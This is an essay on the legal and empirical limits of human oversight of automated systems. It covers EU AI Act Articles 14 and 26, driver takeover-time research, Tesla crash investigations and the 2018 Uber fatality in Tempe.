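| Epistemic access | Only with time to read the file | Enough for visible dangers | Good in general, but too slow to use |
| Self-control | Doubtful after hundreds of cases | Yes, while alert | At most a reflex |
| Fitting intentions | Depends heavily on targets | Yes | Yes |
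| Time | Depends on the workload | Enough for slower faults | Rarely enough |

Because the software waits for the reviewer's answer, the employer determines how much time the reviewer has. A clerk who must make a thousand decisions in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes four minutes, the clerk cannot do the job, no matter how long the software can wait.

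A reviewer who approves everything may be careless, or may be diligently checking a machine that makes no errors. The deployer could find out which by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Reviewers also need permission to override the system. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted jobseekers into categories, where advisers could formally override the result but some local managers discouraged or banned it.

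The guard is more effective than one might expect, because seeing that a robot's arm is about to hit someone doesn't require understanding its software. But the guard is little help when a fault looks like normal operation or when stopping is itself dangerous. A car that halts in the fast lane, for example, may cause a worse accident than the one its supervisor was trying to prevent. Someone with more knowledge than the guard has to work out beforehand how to stop the machine safely.

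Half a second is about enough time to press a button when a light comes on. A supervisor who has only that long to respond has no chance to use the expertise the deployer is paying for.

The expert may still bear some responsibility for taking the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who fails to check the cockpit systems before a flight and later finds that they prevent him from avoiding a collision. Responsibility for the collision can be traced to the missed check. If the pilot checked properly and the fault lay in the design, the designers may be responsible instead. Similarly, if a manager gave the expert a task that no one could do in half a second, the manager's decision deserves more attention than how quickly the expert reacted.

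### Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The system must come with whatever measures are appropriate and proportionate to let its supervisors do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
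- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

Article 26 covers the deployer's side, including the choice of a competent supervisor.

The list roughly matches the conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, except that it barely covers intentions. They also point out that it covers understanding the system's output but not its input. None of the five abilities includes an explicit time requirement, but a court could still read one into the word "effectively", since a stop button that nobody can reach in time does not reduce any risk.

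The law seems concerned with more than a person's presence. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, putting a person between a system and the final decision does not take the system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn its output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that regulators can see whether a company assigned and trained someone, but cannot easily see whether that person can intervene.

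The Act's duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. According to the National Law Review, that regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation will apply from 2 August 2028.

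Negligence law still applies during the delay, so a claimant can argue that a reasonable deployer would already take these precautions. But the EU has dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have eased problems of evidence in such cases. Bauer dates the withdrawal to February 2025 and sees no successor.

### Do these duties reach cars and trading?

People barely oversee machines that act faster than they do. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws, or because it is intended for one of the uses in Annex III.

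Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes some products from almost all of its provisions, including Articles 14 and 26. These products include vehicles subject to type approval, the official check that a model must pass before it goes on sale, even though cars seem an obvious case for the first route. The Act instead amends the vehicle regulations, which are listed in its full title, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under those amendments, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain future vehicle rules.

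Article 14 is one of those requirements, but Article 26 is not, because it is in a separate part of the Act that covers companies' duties. So EU vehicle law may eventually require carmakers to design for effective oversight along the lines of Article 14, but a robotaxi company's duty to appoint a competent supervisor would have to come from somewhere else.

Trading algorithms don't qualify as high-risk by either route, so a bank could have Article 26 duties for its loan-scoring software but not for its trading software. Trading programs that follow a few fixed rules may not count as AI under the Act at all, because its definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate output.

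### Objections to relying on a person

Some critics think the whole approach is a mistake. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) draws on 41 policy documents from around the world. Green argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies then help to legitimise flawed systems. A government can adopt a dubious algorithm and answer complaints by pointing to the official who checks it. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before any policy requires them to.

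Koulu (2020), in *Human Control over Automation*, similarly argues that EU policy ignored earlier research on how badly people control automated systems. The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and sometimes made unsafe or incorrect suggestions. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch these errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the software confidently.

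If Green is right, a court should give a deployer little credit for simply having a supervisor. It should ask how often that supervisor, or someone in the same position, has caught a real fault.

Madeleine Elish is more concerned with what happens to the supervisor, who can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the supervisor absorbs the blame for something they had little ability to control, which protects the organisation or the technology. Calvert and colleagues describe how this can happen in automated cars. The driver can still reach the pedals and wheel, and both the manufacturer and the law may expect them to take over, but in an emergency they may not be able to.

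Vicarious liability reduces the financial risk to employees who supervise automated systems, because an injured person can usually claim from the employer. It does not protect those employees from prosecution or from losing their jobs, and it does not help private motorists, who are not driving for an employer.

Another objection is that oversight gets worse as machines improve. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", a passage the EDPS quotes. People who rarely see a fault stop looking for one, and they get less practice at the work they would have to take over. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted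 for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. The trial shows that trained people follow bad advice, but it does not show that they do so more often as the advice improves.

When a machine improves and its supervisor relaxes, more errors can get through than before. Suppose that a machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 95 per cent of them, so 5 get through. An upgrade cuts the errors to 10, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20 per cent, so 8 get through. If the supervisor had caught only 80 per cent before the upgrade, 20 errors would have got through, and the same change would have reduced that number to 8.

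Human oversight can weaken while safety improves. A machine is dangerous when it is reliable enough to make people relax but still fails often enough to need them. A deployer should measure the supervisor's performance again after each major upgrade, because the supervisor may no longer catch the same share of failures.

### Choosing a job the person can do

Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but they do not think this is a reason to abandon oversight. They cite studies in which people caught a machine's errors. They also describe a method in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a guaranteed minimum probability. If the set has one answer, the software goes ahead with it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks, this method is more accurate than having the person choose from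 every possible answer.

That method works because someone decided what the person's role was. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price recommend more generally that lawmakers choose a role for the human before requiring human involvement. They warn, in a passage quoted by the EDPS, that combining people and machines "can all too easily foster the worst of both worlds". The person can slow the machine down, and the machine's speed can leave the person unable to make an informed decision.

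*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for assigning these roles, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. It distinguishes three things a supervisor might achieve, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when the machine fails or reaches its limits, spotting its errors and deciding whether to override them, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. A deployer who has only prepared a supervisor to take over should not claim the benefits of that closer collaboration.

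The framework also spreads oversight over several layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and then retrain the system or change how the organisation uses it. This layer includes a developer noticing that the system's accuracy has been slipping for weeks. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties.

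This is a good answer to the problem of the expert who has only half a second to act. That person could study last week's near misses, with time to use what they know, and recommend changes before the next failure. Such work cannot protect anyone from a fault already in progress, so a fast machine would still need a safeguard that acts as fast as it does. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, which might need guardrails before deployment.

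They turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, two people were formally in charge of oversight, and writing down their roles usefully revealed a risk that neither would feel responsible. But the four trials mainly show that the template helps people think about oversight. They did not measure whether the oversight made harm less likely and less severe, which is how Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight.

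## How well people supervise a car that drives itself

Driving is one of the few jobs in which researchers have repeatedly measured how well people take over from a machine. They have put thousands of volunteers in simulators, and some on test tracks, let the car drive itself, and timed how quickly people responded when they had to take over. The results suggest that most drivers react within a few seconds, which is often too slow at motorway speed. Drivers who react in time may still do the wrong thing.

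### The trouble with watching

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing signals on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem using a plain dial whose pointer moved one step every second. Volunteers had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened about twelve times each half hour. They had nothing else to do and knew exactly what to look for, but they caught roughly 85 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 75 per cent afterwards, according to results Mackworth published in 1948. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement.

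In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge applied this finding to factories and cockpits and called the monitor's task impossible. She wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens. She added that an operator who takes over needs time to work out what the machine has been doing. Some process operators came in before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but a driver who has to take over at 100 kilometres an hour has no such chance to prepare.

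People also check a machine less when it usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people doing several tasks at once caught far fewer of an automatic system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. Complacency comes from trust, so a rest break may do little about it, even if the break helps with the vigilance decrement caused by watching for a long time.

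Level 2 drivers, who must watch the road throughout, are exposed to both. If such a car needed its driver to step in once every 10,000 kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would have to do so about once every eight months. Mackworth's volunteers missed some signals even though one came every two and a half minutes on average.

### Five seconds, seven seconds and no hurry

Most takeover experiments concern Level 3, where the driver may do something else until the car issues a request to intervene. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 kilometres an hour. They told the volunteers that the system was flawless and would alert them if it needed help, and gave them a distracting task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash blocking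 the lane, and an alarm sounded. It gave half the volunteers five seconds before they would have hit the wreck, and the other half seven. Another 17 people drove the same route by hand, without an alarm.

The volunteers who braked did so after 2.06 seconds on average when given five seconds' warning, and after 3.10 seconds when given seven. Steering came slightly later in both groups. Taking longer to act when given more warning is sensible if the volunteers spent the extra time looking around.

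Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers in which nothing was wrong, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Their 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control at a simulated 70 miles an hour. At that speed, a car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest handover. Drivers took longer when they were reading, and their times varied more.

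These drivers had no reason to rush, so 25.7 seconds should not be read as the time a driver needs in an emergency. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, put the median for unhurried handovers 2.1 to 3.5 seconds above the median under time pressure, depending on what the driver was doing. A carmaker can plan the handover for a motorway exit a minute ahead, so that even the slowest drivers have time to take over, but it can't do that for an obstacle.

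### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a request to take over or a hazard and the driver's first intervention, usually with the brake or steering wheel. The studies supplied 520 average or median times, one per experimental condition. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

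Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in conditions with an immediate risk of collision and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover times reflect how quickly drivers want to act as well as how quickly they can. This may also be why the researchers found no consistent effect of age.

They also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing laboratories. The table lists some of these time differences and how far a car travels in each at 100 kilometres an hour.

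| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Driver is using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer | 37 metres |
| Driver has their eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer | 33 metres |
| Driver is doing a hands-free visual task | 0.29 seconds longer | 8 metres |
| Car issues a request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds shorter | 16 metres |
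| Driver has already taken over once | 1.00 second shorter | 28 metres |
| Request has a sound, compared with only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter | 39 metres |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound rest on five or fewer studies each, so they are rough.

Real drivers may take over more slowly than the averages suggest. In most of the studies, participants took over more than once, and practice made them faster. The reported averages also left out participants who failed to react at all. Researchers often didn't record how long the car had been driving itself, so Zhang and colleagues could not test whether longer drives led to slower takeovers. Eriksson and Stanton's takeover requests came only 30 to 45 seconds apart. The best-known figure therefore barely reflects the vigilance decrement, the oldest finding in the field.

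The studies may also overstate how long drivers take to react. Almost all of them used simulators, and someone who knows that a crash will not hurt may react more slowly than a driver on a real road. Zhang and colleagues say their results cannot establish how much warning is safe, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average.

### Stopping from 100 kilometres an hour

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 kilometres an hour, or 27.8 metres a second, when a stationary lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead. The system does not react. The driver takes the average 2.72 seconds to intervene and then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres a second every second.

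*stopping distance = speed × takeover time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

*= 27.8 × 2.72 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 76 + 48 = 124 metres*

Without braking, the car would reach the lorry, 100 metres ahead, in 3.6 seconds. The car needs 48 metres to stop, so the driver has only 52 metres, or about 1.9 seconds, in which to start braking. The driver starts too late, and the car hits the lorry at about 70 kilometres an hour.

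| Driver | Time to intervene | Distance needed to stop | Result with the lorry 100 metres ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving by hand | 1.23 seconds | 82 metres | Stops 18 metres short |
| Average in urgent takeovers | 2.25 seconds | 111 metres | Hits it at about 47 km/h |
| Average across all takeovers | 2.72 seconds | 124 metres | Hits it at about 70 km/h |
| Average plus the delay for a handheld device | 4.05 seconds | 161 metres | Hits it at 100 km/h, before braking |

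The first row uses the average for manual drivers in the five-second condition of Gold and colleagues' experiment. Only four people contributed to it, because the researchers excluded one who had moved before the obstacle appeared. The calculation also understates the room everyone needs, because it assumes full braking from the first touch of the pedal. All four would need more room on a wet road.

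A better sensor could change the result more than a better driver could. If the car detected the lorry 200 metres away and sounded an alarm, even the driver with the phone would stop in time. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles, rather than new kinds of alarm that save a fraction of a second.

### A fast response can still be a bad one

Takeover time ends when the driver first acts. Gold and colleagues stopped timing when the driver had turned the steering wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10 per cent of the way down. A driver can do either without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

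The volunteers often seemed not to know whether the next lane was clear. Few of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot, and the lane was clear only because the researchers had kept it clear. In the five-second group, three people were overwhelmed and made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The volunteers also braked and swerved much harder than people driving by hand. Their peak acceleration averaged 6.81 metres per second squared, compared with 2.89 for the manual drivers.

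Two more seconds of warning didn't clearly fix this. The seven-second group's peak averaged 5.67, about three times that of the corresponding manual group, and was not statistically significantly different from the other automated group's. With only 15 and 13 people in the automated groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that judged less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate.

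In court, a log showing that the driver reacted after two seconds does not prove that the driver had regained control. A violent swerve is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because people who have just stopped reading and have five seconds to avoid a crash tend to swerve.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The Level 3 experiments deliberately distract the driver. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road already, and so should not need extra time to look up before taking over. In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers took over in an average of 2.14 seconds in Level 2 conditions and 2.80 seconds at higher levels, but only 62 of the 520 observations came from Level 2.

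A test-track study suggests that watching is not enough to supervise a self-driving car. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three experiments in which 106 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the supervisors had to deal with themselves.

Reminders from the car kept drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road ahead. Some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed into an object while looking at it.

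Victor and colleagues attribute this to a mistaken expectation. The drivers saw the object but did not understand they needed to act, probably because the car had handled everything else for half an hour. In Sterz and colleagues' terms for effective oversight, these drivers had causal power and could see the danger, but they lacked the essential knowledge that the car would not avoid the object.

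The 28 per cent is a test-track result, not an estimate of how many drivers would crash on a public road. People on a test track may assume that the organisers will keep them safe, and hitting a garbage bag is not always a mistake. But the study undermines the common assumption that a driver who hits something in plain view must have been looking at a phone. It also means that a deployer can't show that supervision worked just by producing video of an attentive supervisor.

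### Cameras, alarms and shared control

Many Level 2 cars monitor their drivers. The older method measures small forces on the steering wheel to tell whether someone is holding it. A newer one uses a camera pointed at the driver's face to estimate where the driver is looking and whether their eyes are open. If the driver seems inattentive, the car usually starts with a visual reminder, then adds sounds or vibrations, and may eventually slow down or switch off the driver assistance.

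Victor and colleagues found that reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. This helps, because a driver who is looking at the road can at least respond to the hazards they recognise. But a camera monitoring the driver cannot detect when someone looking at a stationary lorry expects the car to brake.

Drivers can also learn to satisfy an attention monitor without paying attention, for example by nudging the wheel every so often while thinking about something else. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. They triggered nearly 4,000 attention reminders and usually responded within a few seconds. Over time, fewer of the warnings escalated. The institute's researchers took this as evidence that reminders change behaviour, but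 cautioned that drivers could answer them without becoming more attentive.

In 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems, including how they monitored drivers and what they did when a driver stopped responding. It rated 11 "poor" and none "good". The ratings do not directly measure crash rates, but they suggest that many carmakers were not yet using safeguards that were already available.

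Some of the other improvements are cheap. Drivers respond faster to a warning with a sound than to a light on the dashboard. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers to take over, and keeping them off handheld devices wherever a takeover could be urgent. A taxi company could impose both rules on its staff immediately. A carmaker selling to the public has less influence, because few buyers will take a course in supervising a car.

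Under shared control, the driver keeps steering while the car adds force to the wheel or corrects small errors, so the driver is never only watching. Victor and colleagues argue that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable to drivers that they have to stay involved. Shared control is harder to sell, because many people buy automation to do less, and a car that makes them keep steering offers little relief on a long journey.

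Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the machine, which doesn't get bored waiting for a rare event, intervenes only when the person makes a mistake. Automatic emergency braking works this way. The IIHS has found that it cuts rear-end crashes by about half. No one has shown nearly as large a benefit from people supervising partial automation.

### What the crash records show

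In 2024 the same institute examined crash and insurance records for Nissan and BMW vehicles and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what features such as emergency braking already prevented. It concluded that partial automation is a convenience and that buyers should not treat it as a safety feature. The result isn't evidence that partial automation causes harm, and the records generally didn't show whether the driver had switched the system on.

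The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, identified 467 relevant crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 of the crashes NHTSA examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those it was visible for ten or more.

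Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time, so these drivers had enough time for an ordinary takeover. They seem to have lost that time before they noticed the hazard or understood that they had to act, as Mackworth's and Victor's results would suggest. This also makes it harder for whoever was responsible for keeping the driver attentive to claim impossibility as a defence.

More recent investigations concern Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name is also Level 2. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining how the system performs in reduced visibility, and its records list nine crashes, one of them fatal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the regulator moved the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before a possible recall, in March 2026. The investigation covers more than three million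 vehicles. In the crashes that prompted it, the system did not detect the poor visibility until immediately before impact, too late for a warning to help, so the driver would have had to notice the problem first.

A separate NHTSA investigation, which began in late 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas using the technology reportedly broke traffic laws. According to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), the incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. Over the past decade, the regulator has opened 46 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal.

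These counts are not crash rates. Teslas may appear in them often partly because millions are on the road, and because they transmit more data and attract more attention than most cars. To say whether supervised automation is more dangerous than ordinary driving, researchers would need to know how far people drove with the system on, and compare the results with similar cars on similar roads. Tesla publishes favourable figures, claiming one major crash per several million miles under supervision. But those figures measure the driver and the system together, so researchers can't use them to work out how often the driver prevented a crash, or how safely either would drive alone.

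### When the intervention does the harm

Human intervention doesn't always make an automated system safer, though people discussing oversight tend to assume it does. In 111 of the 467 Autopilot crashes, the car left the road after the driver had unintentionally disengaged the automatic steering, apparently without realising it.

A fatal crash on 19 June 2026 involved a different kind of override. A Tesla Model 3 drove through the front of a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published its preliminary findings in July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The car was travelling at more than 70 miles an hour on a street with a limit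 of 30, and it went straight on where the road ended at a junction.

It is less clear why the driver pressed the pedal. According to court records described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the driver, who was making DoorDash deliveries, remembered using the self-driving mode on a highway and then "passed out". Tests found no alcohol or street drugs, and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. The pedal went all the way down within six seconds, and nobody touched the brake. Investigators also found searches on the driver's phone, including "Tesla FSD too timid".

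Those searches might suggest an impatient driver who wanted the car to go faster. But the driver never braked or tried to turn away, which would also fit someone unconscious with a foot on the pedal. ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter and that the driver had not entered a plea by mid-July. The NTSB has established that the driver overrode the software, but it has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash. The Next Web's summary overstates this by saying the NTSB found that the driver, not the software, caused the crash.

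Tesla denies that its software was responsible. In ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026), Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, says the system drives slowly through residential streets. If he is right and the accelerator data are accurate, the street would probably have been safer if the driver had done nothing.

Drivers need to be able to overrule the car, for example to accelerate off a railway crossing if a Level 2 system stops there. But a car that responds to every press of the pedal relies on the driver being conscious and having sensible intentions, and people who argue for human oversight make the same assumption. Some manufacturers fit systems that cut the power when a driver floors the accelerator towards an obstacle, on the assumption that the driver has probably hit the wrong pedal. Designers could apply the same reasoning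 to a car heading for a house at more than twice the speed limit.

The victim's family is suing both Tesla and the driver for negligence. If the driver pressed the accelerator on purpose, breach will be easy to prove. If the driver lost consciousness without warning, many American courts would accept that as a defence, and the claim against Tesla would become more important. The family would then have to name a precaution that Tesla failed to take and show that it would have worked. The obvious candidates are a monitor that detects when the driver is unconscious and a system that then limits the accelerator.

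## Who answered for crashes under human supervision

The lawsuit over the death in Katy has not reached a verdict, but two earlier deaths show who tends to be held responsible. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the employee supervising it was looking down. The employee pleaded guilty to a crime, and Uber settled with the family. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a young woman while its driver reached for a dropped phone. A jury blamed both the driver and Tesla, and Tesla has appealed.

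### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber was testing its own driving software on modified Volvo XC90s. The company designed the software to do all the driving on routes it had mapped, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. On 18 March 2018 that employee was Rafaela Vasquez. Just before 10 p.m., the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h) when Elaine Herzberg, 49, pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk.

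The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which drew on the car's data and on video from a camera facing the driver.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
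| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Is looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", with no predicted conflict | Is looking down |
| 1.5 | Herzberg is "other" again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Herzberg is a "bicycle" directly in the car's path, and the software suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about now |
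| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The software disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The radar detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had not programmed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

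Uber had also restricted what the car could do in an emergency. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software waited one second in case the danger was a false alarm or the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when that second began. If the crash was still unavoidable with the hardest braking Uber allowed, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber relied on Vasquez to brake in an emergency, but the car gave her only a fifth of a second's warning.

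The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that, with the factory system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, found on a closed course that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a lot before hitting it.

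### Would an alert driver have stopped?

The NTSB thinks that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site and Herzberg had just entered the neighbouring lane. The road was lit and nothing blocked the view. The investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. A driver who noticed Herzberg when the radar detected her would have had 3.5 seconds to brake.

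The 1.9 seconds is a cautious figure. It seems to subtract the whole time the car takes to stop from the time to impact, but a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. The stopping-distance formula gives a later deadline, using the 9 metres per second squared of deceleration that police thought possible on that road:

*latest braking point = 74 − 20² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 52 metres after the curve*

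At 20 metres a second, the car takes about 2.6 seconds to reach that point. A driver who needed 2.25 seconds, the laboratory average for urgent takeovers, would have stopped about seven metres short of Herzberg, assuming the brakes reached full force immediately. A driver who reacted slightly later would have hit her at a much lower speed, or slowed enough for her to get out of the way.

Before the Tempe crash, a driver could have reacted in time, but only barely, and only if they were already looking at the road.

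### Who was watching Vasquez

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

According to the NTSB, a phone was streaming a television programme to Vasquez's account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such activity. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a later account from her lawyers, who said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee, reading a messaging program that Uber staff used. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these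 accounts. The lawyers' version would be worse for Uber, because a company that expects someone to watch the road every second should not give them messages to read.

Uber banned its safety drivers from using phones and could dismiss those who did. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors told the NTSB they rarely reviewed the recordings, and Uber said spot-checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. The Tempe centre had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at a recording of Vasquez before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times under automation without being disciplined, and had received a performance award a few months earlier.

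Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each car. One watched the road while the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave the drivers a tablet that simplified the note-taking and removed the second person, which let it run more test cars. The remaining driver had to watch the road and occasionally look away from it to use the tablet. She no longer had a colleague beside her who might spot a pedestrian or notice that she was watching television.

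The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

After the crash, Uber made three changes that didn't require a technical breakthrough. It put two people back in each car. It installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. It also made it possible to leave Volvo's emergency braking on by changing the frequency of its own radars and working out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority.

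### A plea, a settlement and a one-page letter

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days. The family's lawyer did not disclose the terms, according to Vanian (2018), in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*.

Prosecutors took longer. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She returned the case for a decision on the driver and recommended that an expert work out what someone in the driver's seat would have seen that night.

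Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that, with only one employee in the car, a crash would happen eventually. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

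The case only partly fits the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame. Vasquez had more control than the term implies, because a driver who was looking ahead could probably have stopped. But the prosecutor's remark is also a fair criticism of Uber, which created a job with one duty that people are known to perform badly and then hardly checked whether anyone did it.

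### Negligent supervision twice over

Of the well-known crashes, Uber's comes closest to the old tort of negligent supervision, because the company did a poor job of supervising Vasquez, who was herself supervising the car badly.

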